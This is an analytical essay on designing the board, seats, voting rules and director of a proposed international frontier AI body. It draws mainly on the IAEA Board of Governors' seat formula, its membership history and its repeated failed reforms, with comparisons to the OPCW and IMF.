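# How to choose the board and director of an international AI body

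## What has to be decided when states set up an AI body

Governments that want to do something jointly, such as inspecting nuclear plants or running a particle accelerator, usually create an international organisation by treaty. The treaty has to settle who governs it. In most cases, a board made up of a small group of member states takes the main decisions, and a director heads the staff. Researchers, company executives and heads of government have proposed such an organisation for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Many of them draw on nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Proposals include an oversight agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

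As of December 2026 no international body has power over frontier AI, and states have mostly talked. In July they held the first meeting of all United Nations members devoted to AI governance, in Geneva, according to the European Union's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Later that month 29 countries, including China and Russia, founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) gives its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and mentions no power to inspect a company or stop a model. In November six governments, ten AI companies and a few civil society groups signed a declaration in Paris, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised common methods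 for evaluating models and left oversight to "competent national authorities". In December *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) still treated global guardrails as a goal to be secured, and one that needs the support of the United States and China.

### Assembly, board and director

Most treaty organisations have the same three parts. The first is an assembly of all member states, which usually meets once a year and gives each state one vote. The second is a board, which takes decisions between those meetings. The third is the director and staff, who carry out the organisation's work.

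One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that states comply with the ban on chemical weapons. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its assembly adopts the budget, decides what each state pays, elects the board and appoints the director. The 41-member board submits the draft budget, supervises the staff and considers suspected violations. The staff include the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government.

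If inspectors at a chemical plant have a doubt that they cannot resolve with the host government, the staff must report it to the board. The board consults that government and can ask it to fix the problem by a set date. If the board thinks more is needed, it can inform all member states, bring the matter to the assembly or recommend measures. Grave and urgent cases go straight to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The inspectors do not punish anyone, and the board decides whether a technical finding becomes a dispute between governments, which is a good reason for a state to want a seat on it. An AI regulator would presumably handle doubts about a data centre in much the same way.

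The value of a board seat depends on which powers the assembly keeps. The chemical weapons treaty makes the assembly the principal organ, which oversees the board and can issue guidelines to it. The IAEA statute gives the board authority to carry out the agency's functions. The IAEA's assembly may discuss anything within the agency's remit, but on most subjects it can only make recommendations. It can approve the board's proposed budget or return it with comments, but it cannot write its own. States would probably bargain harder over seats on a board like the IAEA's, because a state without a seat has less chance of getting its way in the assembly.

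### A regulator, a laboratory and a scientific panel

International AI bodies could take quite different forms, and the right board for one may be wrong for another. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early overview of the options, described four models. They fall into three groups based on what their boards would have to do: regulators that inspect, laboratories that build, and panels that advise.

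A regulator sets safety standards and may check that states and companies follow them. With light checking, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. International aviation authorities go further and monitor whether countries have adopted proper rules. Some observers have asked whether AI will need inspections of large data centres, similar to the IAEA's inspections. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as checking gets more intrusive, partly because states fear that inspectors will pass their secrets to rivals.

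A regulator's board has the awkward job of judging its own members. Countries whose companies build frontier models have to belong to the organisation, or it will have little to inspect, but they will want a vote on findings about those companies. A broad membership helps where rules must last, but it is slow, and Ho and colleagues suggest that small groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks at first. They add that a group of like-minded countries decides more easily but then has trouble persuading the rest to join later. They leave open what process would be both legitimate and effective.

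A laboratory uses pooled money to do research or build AI systems. Two of the four models are laboratories. One is a safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The other is a public-private partnership that would develop or buy AI systems and bring them to countries that would otherwise go without. Most of a laboratory board's decisions are ordinary ones, such as budgets and hiring. The hard decision is who may use what the laboratory makes. The partnership exists to spread the technology, yet the most capable systems may be easy to copy and dangerous if misused. A board that includes every country would find it hard to withhold a system from any of them, but a board made up only of funders would give no say to the countries the partnership is meant to serve.

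A scientific panel writes assessments but has no power to give orders, so its influence depends on its credibility. The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One of its recent assessments was written by 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on some 14,000 papers. Government representatives approve the key summaries line by line, but any change must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. For an AI panel, Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the scientists and the governments. They propose broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies and working groups made up mostly of scientists. They warn that these two aims may conflict, since research on the risks of advanced AI was thin when they wrote, and a politically balanced group might find little to agree on.

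One organisation can house more than one kind of body. The OPCW, for example, is a regulator with a small scientific advisory panel inside it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director appoints the panel's members for their expertise after consulting the member states, and they serve as individuals. The panel is separate from the board, whose 41 seats governments argue over.

### Seats

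The first choice is who qualifies for a seat and who does the choosing. There are three main types of seat.

A permanent seat is one that the founding treaty gives to a named state with no end date. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold such seats on the UN Security Council. Member states never have to choose the holders again, but they can replace them only by changing the treaty, however much the world has changed.

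A designated seat goes to a state because it meets a criterion, and comes up for renewal at fixed intervals. At the IAEA, the outgoing board gives seats each year to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Whoever applies the criterion has power over the result. For an AI body, the criterion itself would also be open to argument, because a country might lead in computer chips but have no leading model, or have many users but lead in neither chips nor models.

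An elected seat is one that the assembly fills by vote for a fixed term, as the OPCW's assembly does for all 41 seats on its board. Often the states in an area group, a regional group with seats reserved for it, agree before the vote on who will fill those seats. The OPCW's African members, for instance, pick the nine states that fill Africa's seats.

All of this assumes that only states can sit on the board. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and Ho and colleagues allow for a regulator in which other organisations take part alongside governments. Companies also signed the Paris declaration, along with presidents and prime ministers. But signing a declaration is very different from voting on an inspection report about a competitor, and the boards of the IAEA and the OPCW consist only of states.

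### Terms and rotation

States must also decide how long board members serve. Short terms let the board follow changes in the world, while long ones give members time to learn the job. Staggering the terms, so that only part of the board changes at once, eases this trade-off. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, board members normally serve two years, but 20 of the 41 chosen at the first election received one-year terms, so about half the seats have come up for election each year since.

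The treaty must also settle whether a member may serve consecutive terms. A seat rotates when it passes from one state to another, either because the holder may not serve again immediately or because a group takes turns holding it. One OPCW seat, for example, alternates between Asia and the Latin America and Caribbean group.

If a body has 190 members and a 35-seat board with two-year terms, even rotation gives each state a seat for two years in about eleven. If ten seats are reserved for the leading AI countries, the other 180 states share 25 seats, and each sits for two years in about fourteen. For a small state, that is a modest loss. It would probably mind more that the ten leading countries are always on the board while every other state has to rotate.

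### Votes and the director

A board seat matters less if its holder is always outvoted. On many boards each member has one vote, and the treaty sets how many votes a decision needs. Small differences in the wording of that rule matter a lot. The OPCW's board needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, for decisions of substance. Fourteen states can therefore block a decision by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The IAEA board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, so members can't block a decision by staying away unless enough do so to prevent a valid meeting.

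A veto is one member's power to block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution on a matter of substance.

Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, based for example on how much money they pay in or how much they use a service. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a country's votes depend mainly on a formula that reflects the size of its economy. Weighted voting can give a member a veto even if the treaty doesn't mention one. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it can block them alone. For an AI body, the share of votes needed to pass a decision is therefore as sensitive as how the votes are divided.

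States also care who becomes director and who can dismiss them, because the director runs the staff, who see the raw evidence first. At the OPCW the assembly appoints the director on the board's recommendation. At the IAEA the board appoints the director with the assembly's approval. Both directors serve four-year terms. Neither the chemical weapons treaty's article on the OPCW nor the IAEA statute's article on staff has a procedure for dismissing a director.

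### The conflict behind the choices

States that have the technology will not submit to a board they cannot influence, and states without it will not accept one they can never join. Nearly every choice above gives one group something at the other's expense.

Both positions already appear in AI diplomacy. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland and signed in September 2026 by leaders of about 20 countries, asks UN members to explore creating an international institution. The United States and China did not sign it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The call did not propose board seats, but a regulator without those two countries would miss most of what it was meant to regulate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for the other position in Shanghai in July, saying that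 "every nation needs a seat at the table," as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The leading states could form a club and exclude the rest. Hatz notes a standing criticism of that idea, that it would deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, as critics say the nuclear rules have done. A practical objection is that misuse and accidents cross borders, and if the cost of building dangerous models keeps falling, the club will eventually need the cooperation of countries it left out.

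A similar conflict helped to defeat the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Other historians also blame the early Cold War, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics, so a better-designed board might not have saved the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both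 wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Still, some board designs are more open than others to the charge of locking in a lead. Permanent seats for the countries that lead in AI today would invite that charge. Designated seats are less exposed to it, at least on paper, because a country that falls behind can lose its seat to one that catches up.

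## How the IAEA fills its 35 board seats

Since 1957, the IAEA has reserved board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Those countries have to qualify again every year, but the ones that fall behind seem to lose their seats only rarely. Although a few borderline states gain and lose seats, sometimes alternating with a neighbour, the 2025–26 list still included every country that held such a seat on the first board.

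### The formula

Article VI of the IAEA statute splits the board into designated and elected members. At least sixty days before each year's assembly, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic energy technology, which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The statute also names eight areas: North America; Latin America; Western Europe; Eastern Europe; Africa; the Middle East and South Asia; South East Asia and the Pacific; and the Far East. If an area has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that area. Designated members serve for one year.

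The number of designated seats can therefore vary. At present there are 13, because the ten leave three areas without a member. If the ten came from all eight areas, the board would have 32 members instead of 35.

The assembly elects the other 22 members for two years, 11 each September. Twenty of these seats belong to single areas: five to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seat, but its two members, Canada and the United States, hold designated ones. The last two seats are "floating" seats, each shared by three areas. One goes to a state from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East. The other goes to a state from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia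 and the Pacific.

A state that has just held one of the twenty area seats may not win a seat in the same category for the next term. Because the restriction applies only to that category, the state can move straight from an elected seat to a designated one.

### The board of 2025–26

The newest full list of board members on the agency's website (IAEA, 2025) covers September 2025 to September 2026. That list is alphabetical, but the table below groups the members by area, using the board's list of designated states in *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (IAEA, 2025) and the previous year's election results (IAEA, 2024).

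| Area | Designated | Elected, term ends 2026 | Elected, term ends 2027 | Elected seats reserved for the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | – | – | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | Argentina, Colombia, Venezuela | Chile, Peru | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Italy, Luxembourg | Belgium, Portugal | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | Georgia | Lithuania, Romania | 3 |
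| Africa | South Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco | Niger, Togo | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | Pakistan | Jordan, Saudi Arabia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | Thailand | – | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | – | Philippines | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 11 | 20, plus 2 floating |

North America, Western Europe and the Far East each have more than one designated member, eight in total. All eight must be among the ten, because the board adds a state to represent an area only if that area has nobody in the ten. The other two must come from the five areas with a single designated member, and Russia and India are the obvious candidates. That would leave Brazil, South Africa and Australia as the three regional additions.

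The board doesn't say which states it counts among the ten, so some guesswork is unavoidable. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the board's composition that draws on the agency's archives, Mayhew (2026) found that the board had made the distinction explicit only once, for the first assembly in 1957.

In most areas, the number of elected members matches the quota. Africa has one more than its reserved four, and the Middle East and South Asia has one more than its reserved two, so each of these areas holds one of the two floating seats. Only one of those seats is open to African states, so Africa holds that one and the Middle East and South Asia holds the other.

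A year later one of those seats moved from Africa to South East Asia and the Pacific. In September 2026 the assembly elected Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). Three African members left the board and two joined, while South East Asia and the Pacific lost Thailand and gained Malaysia and New Zealand.

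The statute guarantees Africa only four elected seats. Africa had six members on the 2025–26 board because the board had also designated South Africa and another African country held the floating seat. If South Africa kept its designation, Africa's total fell to five in the election that brought Angola onto the board. However, allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reported that Angola's embassy in Vienna had announced the country was joining six seats reserved for Africa.

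### Who loses a designated seat

Designated seats, which go to the countries most advanced in the world or in their area, expire every year, but largely the same countries held them in 1957, 1973 and 2025. The ten holders in 1957 were Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten are on the 2025–26 list, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, along with China, Germany and the Netherlands. Of the 12 designated members in 1973, 11 also had designated seats in 2025, and the twelfth, Italy, had an elected one. At least one country, South Africa, dropped out and returned between the years compared here.

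A country can lose its designated seat and stay on the board by winning an elected one, as Belgium did in the most recent change. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists Belgium among the 13 designated members, and the following year's list differs only in replacing Belgium with the Netherlands. The Netherlands had won an elected seat in 2023, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *IAEA elects new members to board of governors* (2023), and that term ended in September 2025. It then took Belgium's designated seat, while Belgium won an elected one. The two countries probably agreed to take turns, since it's unlikely that the Netherlands overtook Belgium in nuclear technology just as its elected term ended.

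Brazil and Argentina seem to do something similar. Brazil held Latin America's designated seat in 1957, 1973 and 2025, and Argentina held it in 1963. Each time, the other country had an elected seat. In September 2026 Brazil won an elected seat just as Argentina's elected term ended, so Argentina has most likely taken the designated seat.

The 2025 board gives a more direct reason to doubt that the board works from a strict ranking. Western Europe's four designated members must all be among the ten most advanced in the world, so that year the ten included the Netherlands but not South Korea. South Korea runs more than twenty power reactors and has sold reactors abroad, while the Netherlands has one power reactor, though it also enriches uranium. One could still argue for the Netherlands, since the statute does not define "most advanced" or say how to measure it. But South Korea would rank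 higher on most measures an engineer might choose, and it has had to wait its turn for elected seats, most recently winning one in 2023.

The voting rules favour the countries that already hold designated seats. The outgoing board chooses the designated members, and these countries have 13 of its 35 votes, so they need only five more for a majority. Other members may also be reluctant to challenge them. If the board replaced Japan with a country from another area, for example, Japan would start competing with its neighbours for the Far East's elected seat.

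Incumbency only partly explains why the same countries keep their seats. Nuclear power is an old technology whose reactors run for decades, so even an honest ranking would probably list the United States, Russia, France and China year after year. Countries' rankings in AI could change faster. An AI body that copied Article VI might therefore see more turnover than the IAEA has, but only if its members agreed in advance on how to measure a lead and on who, other than the current seat holders, would measure it.

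Governments have long treated the designated seats as close to permanent. In 1969 the United States told a committee reviewing Article VI that the board already had "11 de facto permanent members", according to Mayhew. From 2015 Iran objected to the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states, arguing that it placed the more representative assembly beneath a body that most members could never join. The board had repeatedly censured Iran over its nuclear programme, but Iran's description of the membership seems accurate.

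The British and American replies didn't really contest Iran's criticism. The United Kingdom insisted that the board was the agency's highest policy-making body. The United States said the right way to change the board's composition was through an amendment the assembly had approved in 1999. Too few members had accepted that amendment for it to take effect. Iran was wrong, though, to suggest that most members could never sit on the board, since most can serve for two years at a time after a long wait.

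A country can lose its designation for bad behaviour, but it doesn't always. In 1977 the board designated Egypt instead of South Africa, which was then under apartheid. In June 2026 it designated Russia again for the coming year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it unacceptable that a designated member continued to violate the territorial integrity of Ukraine, another IAEA member. The same statement acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI, where the only test is technology. Keeping to that test has an advantage for a regulator, since a country that everyone distrusts may be the one it most needs to inspect, and expelling it from the board could push it out of the organisation. The drawback is that the other members have to share decisions about inspections with a government they accuse of attacking one of them.

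### Waiting for a turn

The other members reach the board through their area groups, each of which decides by its own procedure whose turn it is. If a group nominates only as many candidates as it has seats, the assembly has little left to decide when it votes.

The IAEA had about 180 members in 2025, based on Mayhew's report that two-thirds of the membership came to 120 states. Excluding the 13 designated states and the 12 that belong to no group, about 155 states share the other 22 seats. If they took equal turns, each would sit on the board for about two years in every fourteen.

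States don't return to the board equally often. Romania joined in 2025 for the first time since 2010 (Marica, *Romania elected to IAEA Board of Governors for first time since 2010*, 2025). Saudi Arabia also won a seat that September (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia elected to IAEA Board of Governors*, 2025), after only a year off the board. The ban on immediate re-election forces a state to step down but doesn't determine who comes next, so a group can bring back its most influential members after a short break and leave others waiting much longer.

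### States in no group

Article VI requires the assembly to fill every elected seat, including the two floating ones, with a state from one of the named areas, so a state that belongs to no area group can't be elected. In principle it could still be designated as one of the ten most advanced countries, since geography doesn't affect that choice, but very few states have a realistic chance of that.

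The statute names the areas but doesn't list the countries in each. The agency's staff don't assign countries to groups, and no group has to accept an applicant. A group's membership doesn't have to match geography either. Diplomats call states that belong to no group "arealess", and there were 17 of them in 2023.

Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer of uranium, belonged to none of the IAEA's regional groups. In 2021 it told the assembly that it had been trying to join one for 30 years and was still excluded, even though it met all its obligations as a member. It argued that this conflicted with the sovereign equality of members, which Article IV of the statute lays down. In 2023 the assembly adopted a resolution on the problem by 99 votes to two, with 16 abstentions, but the text was weak. It encouraged the groups to be flexible and endorsed a "Group of Friends of Arealess States" to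 work on the problem. The assembly had no power to place a country in a group against the group's wishes.

The Friends made two proposals, neither of which was adopted. Under the first, a group that had left an application unanswered would once give up one of its elected seats to a state without a group. The second assigned each of the 17 states to a group, placing Kazakhstan in Eastern Europe and Israel in Western Europe.

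Existing members of a group had a reason to hesitate before admitting another state. In the Far East group, China and Japan hold designated seats. Before Kazakhstan joined, the other five states shared one guaranteed elected seat, so each could expect two years on the board in every ten. With a sixth state, that falls to two years in every twelve. In a 2025 complaint, the Government of Kazakhstan quoted a joint statement of June 2024 in which South Korea supported its entry to the group, provided that this did not affect South Korea's own status on the board. Kazakhstan accused South Korea of failing to keep the promise. Read strictly, the condition was almost impossible to meet, because any new member makes the others wait longer for a seat.

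Kazakhstan finally forced a decision shortly before the assembly of September 2025 by nominating itself for the Far East's elected seat, which the group had expected to go to the Philippines. This threatened a contested election, and some governments feared that the dispute would take over the whole conference. Mayhew writes that after negotiations on the floor, the two sides agreed that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would enter the Far East group unless someone objected before the board met in November. The Philippines won the seat.

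Kazakhstan reportedly asked for a decision separate from Kyrgyzstan's. Mayhew suggests it may have wanted to make any government that refused do so by name. Nobody blocked it, and Kazakhstan became the group's eighth member on 21 November 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025). Kyrgyzstan is not a member of the group.

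Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia and Nepal have also joined groups since 2023, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts to Promote the Principle*. Twelve states still had no group in September 2026. Judging by the Friends' plan, they are Israel, Laos, four Central Asian countries and six Pacific island states.

The founders of an AI body could avoid this problem fairly easily if they acted early. They could attach a list of groups to the treaty, or let any state without a group stand for a seat open to all. Either would be much harder to add later, once the members of each group were used to how long they had to wait for a seat.

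### What a seat is worth

Each board member has one vote on decisions that the rest of the membership mostly hears about afterwards. The most serious decisions concern countries that violate their undertakings. Inspectors report violations to the director, who must pass the report on to the board. If the board agrees that a country has committed a violation, it calls on the country to remedy it and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the country doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the board can cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of materials. It can also recommend that the agency's assembly of members suspend a persistent offender, which requires a two-thirds vote.

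The board also approves the agreements that set the terms of inspections in each country, as well as the publication of the agency's safety standards. It decides which aid projects the agency supports, and no new state can join without its recommendation. The director works under the board's control.

For most of these decisions, 18 votes are enough if all 35 members vote. No member has a veto, so even the United States or Russia can lose. Designated members have no more votes than elected ones, but they sit on the board every year, while an elected member must leave after two. Article VI also does not stop a member from voting on its own case. If an AI regulator allowed this, a government could help decide whether one of its own companies had broken the rules.

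The board can't take decisions unless two-thirds of its members, or 24, are present. With only 24 present, 13 votes carry a motion. The annual budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so if everyone votes, 12 members can defeat it. On the 2025–26 board, North America and Western Europe had ten seats. Together with Australia and Japan, they had 12, enough to defeat the budget.

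## Seventy years of attempts to change the IAEA Board

The IAEA's founders disagreed about its board, and members have been trying to change it ever since. Three amendments changing the board have taken effect, and according to the IAEA they are the only amendments to its statute in force. The assembly approved a further enlargement of the board in 1999, but it has yet to take effect.

| Approved | In force | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total |
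|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 (original statute) | 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| 1961 | 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| 1970 | 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| 1984 | 1989 or 1990 | 13 | 22 | 35 |
| 1999 | Not yet | 18 | 25 | 43 |

The agency has grown faster than its board. In 1957 the board had seats for 23 of the agency's 60 members, or 38%. That share fell to a third by 1973 and was about 19% in 2025. The 1999 amendment would raise it only to about 24%.

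### Bargaining over the first board

In 1955 the United States circulated a draft statute with a board of 16. Five seats would have gone to the most important contributors of nuclear material and technical help, and five more to other leading producers and contributors. The assembly would have elected only the remaining six. Forty governments sent comments, including Israel, which complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

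Mayhew found in the agency's archives that most negotiators accepted designated seats for the biggest contributors. The second group of five was harder to defend. Burma feared a "monopoly", and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt said that countries claiming to be ahead in atomic energy should have to prove it. India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

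Belgium, then a major uranium producer, took the opposite view, arguing that producers should have seats by right because there would be no agency without them. Countries with frontier AI companies could make much the same argument today, and it would have some force.

Twelve states settled the text in Washington in 1956 and agreed on a Board of 23 seats. Ten went to the most advanced countries, five chosen from anywhere in the world and five from areas the first five did not represent. Two went to producers of raw materials and one to a supplier of technical assistance, and these three seats rotated every year. The assembly elected the other ten.

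Eleven of the twelve negotiating states held designated seats on the first board. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four producers the statute named to share two seats. Despite its warning, India joined as the most advanced country in South Asia. Many of these countries would probably have qualified under any sensible test, but the founders of an AI body should still expect the states that draft the treaty to give themselves seats.

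When 86 states met in New York that autumn to approve the statute, the twelve defended their compromise against changes. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria wanted two elected seats guaranteed for Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. The proposal failed on a tied vote, according to South Africa's later account.

### Two enlargements in sixteen years

Some of the twelve believed they had an unwritten understanding that three elected seats not reserved for any area would be split, with two going to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. At the first election, in 1957, the assembly chose Egypt but rejected Morocco, the other candidate from Africa and the Middle East. South Africa's delegate later said this had created "a psychological situation of mistrust".

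By 1960 the assembly was asking for an amendment. In 1961 it approved one that added two elected seats and guaranteed three seats to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East together. But it again failed to elect an African country at that session and in 1962. As a stopgap, the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in February 1963, and that autumn Congo and Morocco had seats.

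During the same debate the Soviet Union suggested dividing the board's seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. It said the board "should reflect the world situation as it actually was". If the members had agreed, the statute would have reserved a third of the seats for the socialist bloc, which broke up about thirty years later.

The next enlargement followed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and gave the agency many more countries to inspect. States without nuclear weapons wanted a larger say in the agency that would inspect them. The board set up a committee open to all its members, which had eight competing proposals by February 1970. Pakistan argued that if any countries deserved permanent seats, it was those with nuclear weapons. Belgium wanted to count installed nuclear power and fuel production. Singapore's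 delegate compared Article VI to a hornets' nest and asked the sponsors to give up their "preoccupation with the present" and make the board more flexible.

The board could not agree, so it sent five proposals to the assembly without recommending any of them. The assembly approved a Western-backed plan by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. The plan abolished the three seats for producers and suppliers, made Africa a separate area and raised the total number of board seats to 34. The added seats made room for new nuclear powers. West Germany and Italy, which had not held designated seats in 1963, held them in 1973, as did all ten countries that had held seats as the most advanced in 1957.

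### A seat for China, and a long wait for Africa

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed adding five elected seats to the board, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. Both regions were underrepresented. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members, or 23%, but 15% of the board, while the Middle East and South Asia had 15% of the members and 10% of the board. Pakistan calculated that countries in these regions waited more than nine years on average between turns on the board, compared with less than six elsewhere.

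The United States replied that technology and financial contributions should count as well as geography. Bangladesh said the Americans had found a new definition of fair geographical distribution, based on technical knowledge. Niger pointed out that the two areas included leading producers of uranium. The sponsors soon cut their request to one seat for each area, but that didn't win general support either.

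In June 1984, seven years into this argument, the board agreed to add a designated seat for China, which was joining the agency. According to Mayhew, it did so "unanimously and even without any discussion". The assembly approved the change that year. Canada then questioned whether it was proper to reopen the debate on elected seats so soon after the board had agreed to a new designated one.

China has sat on the board since 1984, but the amendment took effect only in 1989, according to the IAEA, or 1990, according to Mayhew. The old wording may have allowed China to sit on the board before then. It worked like the present formula, but with nine leading countries instead of ten. If the board counted China among the nine and India as the leading country in its own area, the formula would produce 13 designated members instead of 12.

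China was a nuclear-armed state outside the agency, and the members had good reason to want it in. The African countries lacked this advantage because they had already joined. A single seat for China also set no obvious precedent, whereas some members feared that giving Africa more seats would lead every other area to ask for more. An AI body might well repeat this pattern, quickly reaching a deal with an AI power that joins late while everyone else waits a long time.

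The informal standard for agreement had also risen. The statute requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the assembly to approve an amendment, and the 1970 enlargement had passed over open opposition. By 1985 the board's chairman was calling a broad consensus of the whole membership "essential", according to a board record that the IAEA published. Under that standard, a fairly small minority could hold up a change by continuing to object.

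### The argument over a larger board

In the mid-1980s Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden, later joined by Portugal, proposed a board of 44. The IAEA's 1987 report *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* includes both an American paper opposing the idea and the sponsors' reply.

The American paper argued mainly that a larger board would find it harder to reach consensus. The chairman already had to consult 35 members three times a year. With nine more governments able to delay an agreement, the board would face pressure to settle hard questions by vote. Members might also leave the bargaining to their political blocs, which would reduce the influence of individual governments. As the board approached half of the agency's active membership, it could start to behave like a legislature and weaken the assembly. The paper predicted that sessions would last about a third longer but acknowledged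 that the extra cost might be modest.

The five sponsors answered that the board's powers made it more than an executive committee, so its composition should reflect the interests of the whole agency. They thought open discussion on a larger board would work better than the existing private consultations, which they described as "often inefficient". They also wanted a bigger role for medium-sized countries that had nuclear industries and paid a large share of the agency's costs. The sponsors were such countries themselves, and their plan would have raised Western Europe's designated seats from four to seven.

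Neither side offered much evidence. The board had already grown from 23 members to 35, and in 1987 the participants still agreed that it traditionally decided by consensus. This counts somewhat against the American prediction, though it doesn't show that a board of 44 would have managed as well. The objection would carry more weight for an AI board that had to decide within days whether a model was too dangerous to release. Such a board could leave urgent decisions to a small committee or decide by vote.

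### Six formulas and no agreed weights

In 1988 another working group tested six ways of dividing the seats among the areas: by number of member states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of raw materials and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. Each factor favours some areas over others. Counting states helps Africa, counting people helps Asia, and counting contributions helps rich countries.

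The obvious next step was to combine several factors, but a further working group warned in the IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1991) that any discussion of technical criteria would be "extremely difficult". One participant said that some countries no longer saw nuclear power as a realistic source of energy, so members might eventually ask why advancement in it should earn anyone a seat.

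An expert group began work on the criteria in 1995. Two years later the board's chairman reported "a fair measure of support" for them, but the experts could not agree on how much weight each should have. Countries can accept a long list of criteria fairly easily because each can hope to do well on something, but the weights decide who gets the seats. South Korea would rank above the Netherlands if reactors made up most of the score, but could rank below it if uranium enrichment did.

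The founders of an AI body might agree on weights more easily before the first seats are filled, but they would already have a fair idea which countries each set of weights would favour.

### Why the 1999 amendment is stuck

In 1997 the chairman tried to settle all the issues with one package: a 41-member board, the experts' criteria as non-binding guidelines, and a list assigning every member state to an area. All three parts would take effect together or not at all. The African group and Morocco responded with their own proposals, and the package failed.

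The list was the most sensitive part because Israel belonged to no area. In 1998 Kuwait, writing for the Arab members, said they could not accept Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area until there was a just and comprehensive peace. To get round this, Slovenia proposed in 1999 that the board and the assembly would each have to approve the list by 90% of the votes cast, and that any later change would need consensus within each area affected. With those safeguards, the assembly approved a board of 43 that October.

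The amendment can therefore take effect only if two-thirds of all member states accept it through their own constitutional procedures and the board and assembly both adopt the list. If all 35 board members vote, four can block the list. If 150 states vote in the assembly, 16 can block it, fewer than the number of Arab states in the agency.

The assembly sometimes reaches 90%, as it did for its 2023 resolution on states without a group, but that resolution did not assign any country to an area. It has since struggled to agree even on routine business. In September 2026 it adopted none of its five customary resolutions, according to the Russian mission, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some said that having one would be too sensitive, and others said there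 were several.

The amendment is also far short of the national acceptances it needs. By June 2025, 68 states had accepted it and 120 were needed, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*).

The number of acceptances the amendment needs rises as states join the agency. In August 2007 the amendment had 47 acceptances and needed 96. Over the next 18 years 21 more states accepted it, but the number needed rose by 24, so the shortfall grew from 49 to 52. At that pace, the 50 acceptances still missing after Senegal's would take more than forty years, even if no more countries joined.

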